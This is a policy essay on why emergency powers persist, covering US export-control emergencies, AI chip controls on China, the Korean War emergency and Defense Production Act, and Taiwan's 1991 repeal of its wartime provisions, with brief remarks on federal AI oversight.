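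Russia could block the proposal because it had become a member. American officials had opposed its entry because of its arms sales to Iran, but relented in June 1995 after Russia promised to sign no new weapons contracts with Iran. The arrangement names no adversary. The United States wanted to aim it at Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but most other governments preferred a general goal of security and stability. China was not invited, partly because of its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan.

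CoCom is a fairly encouraging example of a measure ending once the threat behind it had ended. Its members recognised that their reason for restricting trade with the East had gone, and they closed the committee themselves. Several of them had always wanted to sell more, which probably helped.

### How an expired law became a national emergency

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict American exports for reasons of national security, foreign policy or short supply at home. The act had a sunset clause, and Congress several times let it expire before agreeing on a renewal. Each time, the president declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and ordered officials to keep enforcing the existing export regulations. The Brennan Center lists six of these declarations.

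| Declared | Revoked | Time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 1983 | December 20, 1983 | 2 months | Congress extended the act |
| March 30, 1984 | July 12, 1985 | 15 months | Congress renewed the act |
| September 30, 1990 | September 30, 1993 | 3 years | Congress extended the act |
| June 30, 1994 | August 19, 1994 | 7 weeks | President Clinton replaced it with the next one |
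| August 19, 1994 | April 4, 2001 | Over 6 years | Congress revived the act |
| August 17, 2001 | Not revoked | Over 25 years | Still in force |

IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and Congress's failure to pass a bill is not one. Presidents therefore described the danger as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology once the Export Administration Act had expired. Later documents shortened the description until the expiry itself became the threat. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency*, Bush wrote in 2001 that the 1994 emergency had dealt with a threat "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act of 1979".

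Presidents declared the two longest emergencies because the Export Administration Act was about to expire on a known date, not because of any surprise. Clinton declared the first in August 1994, one day before the act was due to expire. In late 2000 Congress revived the act, but only until August 20, 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002). President George W. Bush declared the present emergency three days before that date.

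Because the threat was the lack of a statute, nothing Russia or any other country did could end the emergency. Congress could end it by passing an export law, a much clearer end condition than the one in the 2023 investment order because everyone would know when it had been met. But Congress couldn't agree on a law. The Clinton administration proposed a replacement in February 1994, and Senator Mike Enzi, in the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 2001*, counted 12 attempts since then to change the expired law. The Senate passed Enzi's bill in September 2001, but the House never did. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* records that members of Congress were still introducing export-control bills in 2009.

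*Senate Report 107-10*, published by a U.S. Senate committee in 2001, called IEEPA "a poor instrument for maintaining export controls indefinitely". Penalties under IEEPA were lower than under the lapsed act, and litigants had gone to court over the confidentiality of licensing information. Even so, the emergency probably made it easier for Congress to delay new legislation. The controls continued whether or not Congress acted, so members could oppose a particular bill without putting the controls at risk.

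The 1979 act expired under its sunset clause more than once, but the restrictions on exporters stayed in place. The same could happen with the outbound investment scheme in 2032.

### From the Soviet bloc to weapons proliferation and China

The 1979 act was written for a single hostile bloc and a working CoCom, and after March 1994 neither existed. But the United States already had a second reason for many of the same controls. In November 1990, 13 months before the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. On September 30, 1993, Clinton revoked one export-control emergency and declared a new emergency over weapons proliferation. In November 1994, he combined the proliferation emergencies into a single one. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, and remains in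 force.

Western export controls had targeted China since the early Cold War, so American restrictions on it did not begin with AI. By 2018 Washington's main worry had become Chinese acquisition of American technology with military uses. That August Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act gave the government permanent authority over dual-use exports and repealed most of the 1979 act.

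Seventeen years after Bush declared the 2001 emergency, Congress had supplied most of the missing legal authority. The emergency continued because Congress had kept three sections of the old act, 11A, 11B and 11C, and directed the president to carry them out under IEEPA, whose powers depend on a declared emergency. Sections 11B and 11C provide for sanctions on foreigners who help spread missiles or chemical and biological weapons. Section 11A provides for sanctions on foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules and substantially strengthened the Soviet bloc by doing so. The United States therefore keeps a national emergency open partly to punish violations of CoCom's rules that helped the Soviet bloc, although CoCom closed in 1994 and the bloc no longer exists.

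Trump changed the justification for renewing the emergency to fit the new law. Earlier presidents had cited Congress's failure to renew the 1979 act. By August 2019, according to the International Trade Compliance Update, Trump was citing the need to carry out the act's three surviving sections. He gave the same reason in his August 2025 Federal Register notice, but still described the threat as "related to the expiration" of a law that Congress had since mostly repealed.

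The president renewed the emergency again in 2026. The House document containing the latest Federal Register notice is dated August 13, four days before the emergency's 25th anniversary. Congress could make the emergency unnecessary by giving the proliferation sanctions a permanent basis and repealing the section on CoCom. But the arrangement burdens almost nobody, so Congress is under little pressure to change it.

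### Chip controls without an emergency

In October 2022 the Biden administration used its permanent authority over exports to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the aim was to limit China's access to processors that could support advanced AI development and military applications. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, designed less powerful versions for the Chinese market to stay within the limits, and the government later tightened the rules.

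The chip export controls are arguably the most important measure for denying China technology in the AI race. They need no emergency declaration and, unlike the investment emergency, no yearly renewal. They also set no level of Chinese capability at which officials should lift them. If measures without a defined endpoint tend to persist, these controls will probably last and may keep growing.

Three years later, Trump loosened the controls. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. The H200 can train and run advanced AI models. It is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200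 GPUs* (2026). But it is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, which remained banned.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned the decision into a rule. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence. For the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors, they would now judge each application individually, on terms that Financial Express lists:

- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
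- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States for domestic use;
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips;
- the chips incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce official in charge of export controls, said the controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chips out of China could help Chinese competitors. At a press event in March, Huang said Trump did not want to "concede those markets unnecessarily".

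None of these reasons implies that the race was over or that China had become less of a threat. Kessler and Huang argued that selling an older chip under conditions was a better way to stay ahead than refusing to sell it. Staying ahead was thus a justification for the ban in 2022 and for relaxing it in 2026. So officials can drop an AI-race measure while its stated justification still holds, if they come to believe the measure doesn't work.

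Under a truce in the trade war, the Trump administration also had an understanding with China that it would hold off new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. The understanding concerned new restrictions, not the H200 specifically, but it shows that officials were treating export controls partly as something to trade.

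### How many chips China received

Nvidia exported few H200 chips to China at first. In February 2026 it had a licence to export small amounts but had earned no revenue from them, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

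By then Beijing was limiting chip purchases more tightly than Washington was. China's state planning agency approved each purchase and made companies keep most of the chips they could buy under American licenses outside the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Chinese government wants its technology companies to use domestic processors, but these are in short supply, and Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia's chips for training. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. Their combined total was about 5% of the 400,000 or more that Beijing had in January approved for purchase by those two companies and Alibaba.

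Sales then grew. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. It didn't disclose how many were H200s. Financial Express, citing Reuters, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another period, or the count may be too high.

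The direction changed again on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in other countries, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The next day Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang after he resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The January licensing policy still allowed these sales, and Kress did not explain why they had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent.

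Trump and Xi met that same week, and both praised their relationship. Zhu Feng, a Chinese scholar of international relations quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, said the meeting would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China. The rivalry had continued while the government loosened its chip controls and then tightened them.

The H200 decision shows that a denial measure without an endpoint can be loosened, but Trump relaxed only the licensing policy for some older chips and kept both the licence requirement and the authority behind it. The decision also followed pressure that many other measures don't face. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars, its chief executive had access to the president, and the Chinese government had minerals to bargain with.

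### New threats and old authority

Defenders of American export controls can reasonably say that the controls lasted because new dangers replaced the Soviet one. The first proliferation emergency came before the Soviet collapse, so nobody invented it afterwards to save the controls. Russia, the main successor to the old target, joined the new arrangement. If officials had kept the controls only out of habit, they would have had less reason to change the targets. The chips that the government restricted in 2022 did not exist during the Cold War, so restricting them took a new decision.

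But for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, presidents could continue the controls without persuading Congress that these dangers justified them. The stated emergency was the expiry of the 1979 act, which remained expired whether or not proliferation was getting worse. The new threats may still have been good reasons to restrict exports.

CoCom's members could not continue their joint system in a new form without agreeing on what it was for, which took them more than two years and produced a weaker system. In Washington, keeping the controls required only a president's signature once a year, and the president kept full power to refuse an export. Procedure cannot fully explain the different outcomes, since many of the allies had always wanted weaker controls than the Americans did. But the comparison suggests that, although new threats explain whom the United States restricted, its power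 to restrict them never had to lapse because it had no endpoint. The 2018 act has since removed even the yearly signature for most exports. If China stopped being a rival, officials could lift the chip controls but would still have the authority to restrict exports to another country.

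## The Korean War emergency that lasted 25 years past the armistice

President Truman declared a national emergency on December 16, 1950, in the sixth month of the Korean War. An armistice stopped the fighting on July 27, 1953. Presidents kept the emergency powers for another 25 years, until September 14, 1978, the end date that Historydraft's *Korean War* gives. An armistice therefore does not reliably end wartime measures.

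### A declaration wider than the war

China entered the Korean War in autumn 1950, and its troops were pushing American forces back down the peninsula. Truman declared an emergency instead of asking Congress for a declaration of war because he hoped to confine the conflict to Korea, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. But in *Proclamation 2914*, Truman (1950) cited events in "Korea and elsewhere" and described the enemy's goal as "world conquest by communist imperialism". An armistice in Korea could remove only part of this justification, and Truman named no event that would remove the rest.

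The declaration seemed to matter little at first. *The Charlotte News* reported that day that officials called it mainly a rallying cry, since Truman already held most of the powers he needed or could quickly get them from Congress. It did revive a number of dormant statutes. According to the New York Times (1950), most were minor, but some let the government take back airfields and factories built during the Second World War.

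The declaration mattered more later because of how Congress writes emergency laws. Many statutes grant a power during "a national emergency" without specifying which one, so Truman's declaration met the condition in all of them for as long as it remained in force. For example, according to the final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), the president could send military advisers to any country that asked for them, and federal regulators could change the terms of existing broadcast licences.

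The same report describes how later presidents used emergency authority. In January 1968 President Johnson restricted American companies' investments abroad because too much money was leaving the country. He relied on a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, which Congress had extended to peacetime emergencies in 1933. In February 1971 President Nixon suspended the Davis-Bacon Act, which sets minimum wages on federal building projects. Neither decision had much to do with Korea, and Nixon's had no obvious connection with communism either.

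Truman had shown that a president could end an emergency when peace came. The emergencies that President Roosevelt declared in 1939 and 1941 were still in force more than six years after Japan surrendered. When the peace treaty with Japan took effect in April 1952, Truman proclaimed that both had "terminated this day", but he added that the 1950 emergency would continue. The treaty prompted him to end the older emergencies, but he gave up little because the newer one remained in force. The Korean War never ended in a peace treaty, so no later president had the same occasion to end the 1950 emergency.

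### The senators who went looking

The Vietnam War, especially the incursion into Cambodia, alarmed many senators because presidents had sent troops to fight without a declaration of war. In 1971 Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, proposed a committee to study what would happen if Congress ended the Korean War emergency. The Senate set one up the next year, with equal numbers from each party, and Mathias co-chaired it with Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. It began work in January 1973, more than nineteen years after the armistice.

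Church and Mathias wrote in a foreword to one of the Senate Special Committee's working papers that senators had known Congress had delegated a great deal of power, but "of how much power, no one knew". The committee expected to find one emergency and at least 200 special powers, but it found four emergencies and 470 provisions of law that a president could use while any of them lasted.

Even making the list was hard. The staff avoided reading 86 volumes of statutes page by page only because the Air Force had put the whole United States Code on computer tape at a military facility in Colorado. They searched it for phrases such as "national emergency" and "invasion", which returned several thousand passages. Two teams sorted the passages separately, and the staff then checked the remaining ones by hand against the original laws. The Senate Special Committee on Termination of National Emergency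 published the result as *Emergency powers statutes* in November 1973.

The table shows the four emergencies that the committee found, along with the two that Truman had ended in 1952.

| Declared | Reason | Clearest ending | Powers ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1933 | Banking crisis | Banks began reopening that month | September 1978 |
| September 1939 | War in Europe | Japan's surrender, September 1945 | April 1952 |
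| May 1941 | The war's spread | Japan's surrender, September 1945 | April 1952 |
| December 1950 | Korea and communist expansion | Armistice, July 1953 (for Korea only) | September 1978 |
| March 1970 | Postal strike | Strikers went back within days | September 1978 |
| August 1971 | Currency and trade troubles | None | September 1978 |

The postal strike is the clearest case. Nixon declared the emergency so that troops could move the mail. The strike clearly ended almost at once, yet the emergency lasted another eight years.

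The committee blamed the design of the emergency statutes, most of which had no end date and no provision for Congress to review their use. Few people had expected the emergencies to last so long, and the administrations that drafted the statutes had no reason to invite oversight. Truman's emergency could continue without the yearly presidential renewal that national emergencies now require.

The committee took as its guide an opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson suspected that the framers of the Constitution had feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only if the executive uses them under someone else's control. Rossiter had set almost the same condition four years earlier.

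### How Congress ended the old emergencies

Church and Mathias introduced the National Emergencies Act in August 1974. Their first version would have made future emergencies end automatically. In a compromise with the administration, the Senate replaced automatic expiry with a review by Congress every six months. Congress has since almost never carried out these reviews. The House committee responsible was busy with the Nixon impeachment inquiry and with confirming a new vice-president, so the bill died at the end of the year.

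In September 1975 the House restored a weaker form of automatic expiry by accepting an amendment from Representative Spark Matsunaga, under which an emergency lapses unless the president publicly renews it. The House then passed the bill by 388 votes to 5. The yearly notices for the 2023 investment emergency exist because of Matsunaga's amendment.

Almost nobody opposed the bill, but it did not become law until September 1976, and Congress allowed two more years before the old powers ended. Agencies needed the time because they had come to rely on emergency laws for their ordinary work. They could use it to ask Congress for permanent versions of the powers they wanted to keep, though the committee warned Congress not to grant these merely for convenience. Congress also exempted several statutes, including the 1917 law that Johnson had used.

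An inquiry and a statute ended the Korean War emergency. The inquiry took more than three years, even with what a White House memorandum on the finished bill called "significant" cooperation from the administration. By then, the agencies' dependence on the old powers was a larger obstacle to ending the emergency than any argument that the country still faced the danger Truman had described.

### The Defense Production Act

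Congress passed another wartime measure, the Defense Production Act, three months before Truman's proclamation. Truman used it to mobilise industry, and parts of it are still in force.

The original act had seven titles. In 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress renewed three and let the other four expire. This ended presidents' power to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and property loans. The most intrusive economic controls of the Korean War therefore ended in the year of the armistice. Congress only had to decline to renew them, because the act had contained a sunset clause from the start.

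The surviving titles give a president three main kinds of power:

- Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. The president can also control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, but only if it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence.
- Title III lets the president expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
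- Title VII lets the government make voluntary agreements with industry and collect information from companies, and it defines "national defense" for the whole act.

Presidents soon used the act for other wars. In 1966 the government used it to get three million tropical uniforms for Vietnam and to make steel, copper and aluminium producers set aside output for defence. More recent uses go well beyond war. The Congressional Research Service lists vaccines and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, munitions after Russia invaded Ukraine, clean energy under Biden, and minerals and natural gas under Trump. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027.

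Critics say the act has lost its connection with war. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Supporters see this flexibility as a strength, since pandemics and mineral shortages can also leave a country unable to defend itself. After the armistice removed the original reason for the act, Congress kept finding new ones.

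Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act since 1950. The act has lapsed twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025. When most of it expired on September 30, 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could no longer sign new contracts with priority over other customers' orders. They could arguably still place new priority orders under existing contracts. Congress revived the act in November, but only until January 30, 2026, and has since passed two more short extensions.

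The latest extension is in the stopgap funding law of September 2026, which apparently extends the Defense Production Act until December 11. In the draft published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the sentence on the act replaces one date with another and appears between a clause on food aid and one on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Few members can have voted for it because of the Defense Production Act, and anyone who wanted the act to expire would have had to vote against funding the government.

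A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031 and limit when presidents may use Title I. No senator had introduced a matching bill by August. Congress could also renew the act in the annual defence bill, as it did in December 2025, but that bill's future is uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

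The sunset clause made it easy to drop four titles in 1953, when the memory of the war was fresh and many people disliked the controls. After that it mostly produced renewals. This is not necessarily a failure, since a legislature may reasonably decide 53 times to keep a law. But the recent extensions gave Congress little occasion to ask whether it still needed each power in a 76-year-old law.

### Using a Korean War law on AI

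In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, to make AI developers report to the government. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to describe its plans, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. This was a control measure, although Biden justified it mainly by the dangers of the models rather than by competition with China.

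Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The declared dangers had not passed, and companies were training larger models than before. His administration regarded Biden's AI rules as barriers to American dominance, so the race became a reason to end a restriction. An appeal to the race can remove safeguards just as easily as it can impose restrictions, though people who worry that race measures will never end usually have restrictions in mind. It may be as hard to say when those safeguards should return as it is to say when restrictions should end.

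The act came up again in February 2026 in a dispute over military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the department had threatened to use the act to make the company drop those limits. Officials then moved to shut Anthropic out of defence work, which left open whether the act could have forced the company to change its terms.

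By May the White House was considering a different kind of control. According to press reports, officials discussed reviewing models before their release, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a process like the one for approving drugs. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute had shown that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help unskilled attackers carry out extensive cyberattacks.

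In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026), who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that a president cannot make such a review compulsory under existing law. He says Congress did not have this kind of authority in mind when it passed the Defense Production Act. He adds that Congress has had since 2022 to legislate on AI and, after many hearings, has chosen not to. He cites Jackson's opinion in the steel case to show that a president may not simply step in.

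The first objection is persuasive. Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, and Title III lets it pay for more production. Vetting would stop a company from selling a product until an official approved it. The power to control civilian distribution is closer to vetting, but it applies only to scarce materials, and a trained model isn't scarce because a company can copy it at almost no cost. The computing power needed to run the model is scarce, so government lawyers might try to argue that the power applies there. Biden's reporting duty is a poor precedent because requiring information is a much smaller step than forbidding a release.

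Frazier's use of Jackson is more open to dispute. Jackson described presidential power as weakest when a president acts against the will of Congress, and Frazier treats the lack of an AI law as an example. But Jackson had a separate, intermediate category for cases where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, and Congress's silence on vetting seems to belong there. A president would still need some power of his own, so a court could strike down compulsory vetting even then.

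Frazier wants Congress to create a vetting system by statute, with end dates and mandatory reviews. He expects the risks to change as models and tests improve, and fears that a permanent process would "calcify around yesterday's threat models". This is a reason to set an end date even if nobody can say when the race will be over.

### What the armistice was worth

The Korean case weakens the contrast between wars and races, but not conclusively. Truman justified the emergency by citing a worldwide struggle with communism, which continued after 1953. Someone who believes that race measures lack an end condition could argue that this emergency was a race measure from the beginning and lasted for that reason.

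That explanation works for the declaration but not for everything done under it, such as Nixon's suspension of a wage law. Nor does communism explain why the postal-strike emergency outlasted the strike, or why the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 remained in force until 1952. In those cases the reason for the emergency had plainly ended, and the powers continued because no rule required anyone to give them up. Since measures can last for years after a clear ending, the lack of one cannot always be the main reason an AI-race measure persists.

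One could still defend the contrast, because an armistice gives opponents of an emergency a date to cite. In 1971 Mathias could point out that the war had stopped eighteen years earlier, and hardly anyone in either chamber would defend the emergency that remained. The expiry of four titles of the Defense Production Act also suggests that wartime controls are easier to drop when the fighting is ending.

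This reply is right about how such arguments are won, but senators took up this one because of Vietnam. They could have cited the armistice at any time since 1953. Opponents of an AI emergency might also have to wait for an unrelated abuse of power before anyone listened, and their case would then be harder to make than Mathias's was. They could point to the emergency's age, as Goitein did with the one declared after September 11, but a president could answer that the rivalry with China was just as old and still going on.

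## Taiwan's wartime provisions, repealed without a peace settlement

On May 1, 1991, Taiwan ended an emergency that dated from the Chinese civil war of the 1940s. It did so without an armistice or treaty with Beijing, which still refused to rule out taking the island by force. Korea's emergency, by contrast, continued after the fighting stopped.

### Powers for the length of a rebellion

The Republic of China, the state that still governs Taiwan, put a democratic constitution into force in December 1947, while its Nationalist government ruled from Nanjing and was fighting the Communists. The constitution gave the president little power. He could issue emergency orders only after a natural disaster, an epidemic or an economic crisis, and only while the legislature was in recess. He then had to submit them to the legislature within a month.

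Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, expected to become president and wanted a way around these limits. *1948年《動員戡亂時期臨時條款》的醞釀與制定* (Wang, 2025) reconstructs how he got one, using diaries and archives. Chiang's legal adviser borrowed wording from a 1937 rule that had let the head of the defence council bypass normal procedure during the war with Japan. Chiang also asked his ambassador in Washington for the terms of Franklin Roosevelt's War Powers Acts. The foreign minister, Wang Shih-chieh, warned that it would look bad to put a constitution into force and restrict it at the same time.

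He helped propose the measure anyway. The National Assembly, which elected the president and could amend the constitution, adopted the Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of Communist Rebellion in April 1948. "Once the rebellion is suppressed, it will expire," Wang Shih-chieh wrote, as quoted in Taipei Times (2021). The newspaper also reports that the Provisions had a two-year limit. But the Nationalists lost the mainland and retreated to Taiwan in 1949, and in 1954 they extended the Provisions indefinitely.

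The Assembly later widened them. In March 1966, according to the government magazine Taiwan Today, delegates voted overwhelmingly to strengthen Chiang's powers for a "counterattack" on the mainland. By 1972, when the Assembly last amended the text, which appears in the Taiwan Documents Project's *Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of the Communist Rebellion* (1948), the president could do the following:

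- take emergency measures against any imminent danger to national security, with the cabinet's agreement but without the constitution's usual procedure, unless the legislature later changed or cancelled them;
- serve any number of terms, as Chiang did until he died in office in 1975;
- create a body to decide major policy on mobilisation, and reorganise the central government;
- declare the period of rebellion over.

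The Taiwanese law professor Hu pointed out in *Cabinet Rule in the Republic of China* (1990) that the president could use these powers only during the period of mobilisation, but he also decided when that period ended. This breaks Rossiter's rule that the people who hold emergency power should never decide how long it lasts.

The Provisions mainly concentrated power in the presidency. Martial law, which the government imposed on Taiwan in May 1949, governed how the state treated ordinary people. Under it, military courts tried civilians, and the military supervised travel and publishing. Hu describes the two measures together as an "extraordinary system" that operated alongside the constitution and weakened it. Because they were legally separate, the government could later end martial law and keep the Provisions.

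### A parliament from the 1940s

In the late 1940s, voters across China elected the first National Assembly and the first Legislative Yuan, the lawmaking chamber. Assembly delegates had six-year terms and legislators three-year terms. After 1949 the government could not hold elections on the mainland, but it still claimed to represent all of China.

Under the constitution, the delegates' terms ended only when a new Assembly met, so they stayed. The president arranged three one-year extensions for the legislators, and in January 1954 the constitutional court let them continue until successors could be elected. The 1972 amendments confirmed the original members in their seats and promised elections on the mainland as the government recovered each area. Voters in Taiwan had been electing additional members since 1969, but elderly politicians from the 1940s still held large majorities in both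 bodies in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan's New Openness Toward China Raises Hope for Political Reform at Home* (1991).

Only the National Assembly could repeal the Provisions, and most of its delegates had a personal reason to prolong the emergency, because they held their seats on the grounds that the civil war was unfinished.

### From martial law to repeal

President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, lifted martial law on July 14, 1987. The government spokesman, Yu-ming Shaw, said in a statement reproduced in Taiwan Today's *Emergency Decree Lifted* (1987) that the Communist threat "has not diminished" and that the period of mobilisation would continue. The premier justified the change by saying that Taiwan could now manage a crisis "in a democratic manner". Civilians would no longer face military courts, civilian police would control the borders, and a new National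 Security Law would deal with the remaining dangers.

Shaw denied that the new law was martial law repackaged, but critics had some grounds for the charge. The law barred assemblies and associations from advocating communism or the division of the country, according to the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions. Older sedition laws also remained in force. In April 1989, the magazine editor Deng Nan-jung, who had blamed the Provisions for the chaos in Taiwanese politics, burned himself to death when police came to arrest him for sedition.

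The old parliament then provoked a larger protest in March 1990, when thousands of students occupied the square at Taipei's Chiang Kai-shek Memorial Hall. According to Taiwan Today's *Determined Steps Toward Constitutional Reform* (1991), they were protesting partly against Assembly delegates who had tried to use additional lawmaking powers and raise their own attendance allowances. The students also wanted the Provisions repealed. Lee Teng-hui, who had become president in 1988, met their leaders on the sixth day.

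The Legislative Yuan asked the constitutional court the following month whether the original members could stay. In the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (1990), issued on June 21, the judges accepted that keeping them had once been necessary. But they ruled that their predecessors in 1954 had never meant to let members serve indefinitely, and ordered those who had never faced re-election to leave by December 31, 1991. They reasoned that a democracy needs periodic elections and that an exception made in a crisis cannot displace them forever. They did not find that the threat from Beijing had ended or even eased. Critics of AI-race measures need a similar argument, that emergency power must be temporary even if the danger persists. The court may have been following politics more than leading it, since the protests had already made the old parliament hard to defend.

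A week later Lee opened a national conference, where politicians and other public figures broadly agreed to end both the period of rebellion and the Provisions. The ruling Nationalists chose to do this in two stages. The old Assembly would repeal the Provisions and authorise elections, and a newly elected Assembly would then make the larger constitutional reforms, because the public would not accept a new constitutional order written by delegates from the 1940s.

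The old delegates voted for repeal on April 22, 1991. They had less to lose because the court had already set the date they would leave office. On April 30, Lee announced that the period of rebellion would end the next day.

### How Lee redefined the threat

Lee ended the emergency by changing how his government described the Communists. The emergency had rested on the claim that they were rebels against China's lawful government. Lee said Taiwan would now regard them as a "political entity" controlling the mainland, and officials would call them the "mainland authorities". He also said Taiwan would no longer try to unify China by force.

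Giving up that aim mattered because the emergency was supposed to last until the Nationalists had suppressed the rebellion. Such a victory would have been easy to recognize, but it was never going to happen. Chiang Kai-shek's last serious plan to invade the mainland came to nothing in 1965, and his party had more or less abandoned the idea by the end of that decade. The emergency therefore continued for more than twenty years after victory had become unrealistic. Lee could end it without any action from Beijing, just by dropping the claim that Taiwan was trying to win.

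Some Taiwanese thought it was reckless to repeal the Provisions without a peace settlement. Supporters of unification had argued in 1988 that the Provisions gave the government flexibility in a war that was still going on. Before the national conference, Taiwan Today also reported concern about abandoning them while Beijing threatened force and tried to isolate Taiwan abroad. A government that declares a conflict over on its own may give up something it could have traded in negotiations.

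Beijing responded with a friendlier tone. The Communist Party's main newspaper welcomed the decision, and Nieh (1991), in *Zu Taiwans neuer Wiedervereinigungspolitik*, reports that a senior official in Beijing began to describe Taiwan and the mainland as both parts of China, which put them on a more equal footing. But Beijing never renounced force, and in March 1996 it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports before the island's first direct presidential election. That July, Lee complained about Beijing's refusal and cited the 1991 decision as proof of Taiwan's restraint, according to the Office of the President's *President Lee Meets with Foreign Scholars* (1996). His government did not declare a new period of rebellion.

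### What survived in ordinary law

Most of the emergency's legal machinery disappeared between 1987 and 1992, but the government kept some of it under new authority.

| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Military trials of civilians | Ended with martial law in July 1987 |
| Military rule on Kinmen and Matsu, islands near the Chinese coast | Continued under temporary martial law from May 1, 1991, to November 1992 |
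| The president's power to issue emergency orders | Moved into new articles of the constitution in 1991 |
| National Security Law of 1987 | Remained in force, without the reference to the rebellion in its title from 1992 |
| Statute for the Punishment of Sedition | Abolished in May 1991 |
| Article 100 of the Criminal Code, on sedition | Narrowed in May 1992 |

The first round of repeals did not help five people whom police arrested in May 1991 for allegedly belonging to a banned pro-independence group based in Tokyo. A week after the arrests, the legislature abolished the sedition statute that the police had used, so prosecutors charged the five under Article 100 instead. Amnesty International (2021) records that three of them received prison sentences of 18 months to two years that December. The arrests set off mass protests and a campaign against Article 100. Calling for independence remained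 a crime until the legislature amended the article in 1992.

The opposition Democratic Progressive Party also objected to the constitutional articles that replaced the Provisions. According to *History of Constitutional Revisions in the Republic of China*, these articles let the president issue emergency orders to avert an imminent danger to the nation or its people. The Provisions gave the president a similar power, but an order stood unless legislators acted against it. Now the president has to submit an order to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if legislators do not approve it.

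The new articles were also supposed to apply only until China was reunified, so Taiwan had replaced one distant end condition with another. The new condition probably did less harm than the old one, because voters could now remove the people who held the powers.

### How far the example carries

An American president could use Lee's method and decide that Chinese progress in AI, however dangerous, has become a permanent feature of the world and is no longer the "unusual" threat that the 2023 investment emergency requires. The president could then end that emergency without a treaty, a winner or a slowdown in China. Once the Treasury's new rules are in force, the government could rely on the COINS Act, much as Taiwan relied on the National Security Law after martial law ended.

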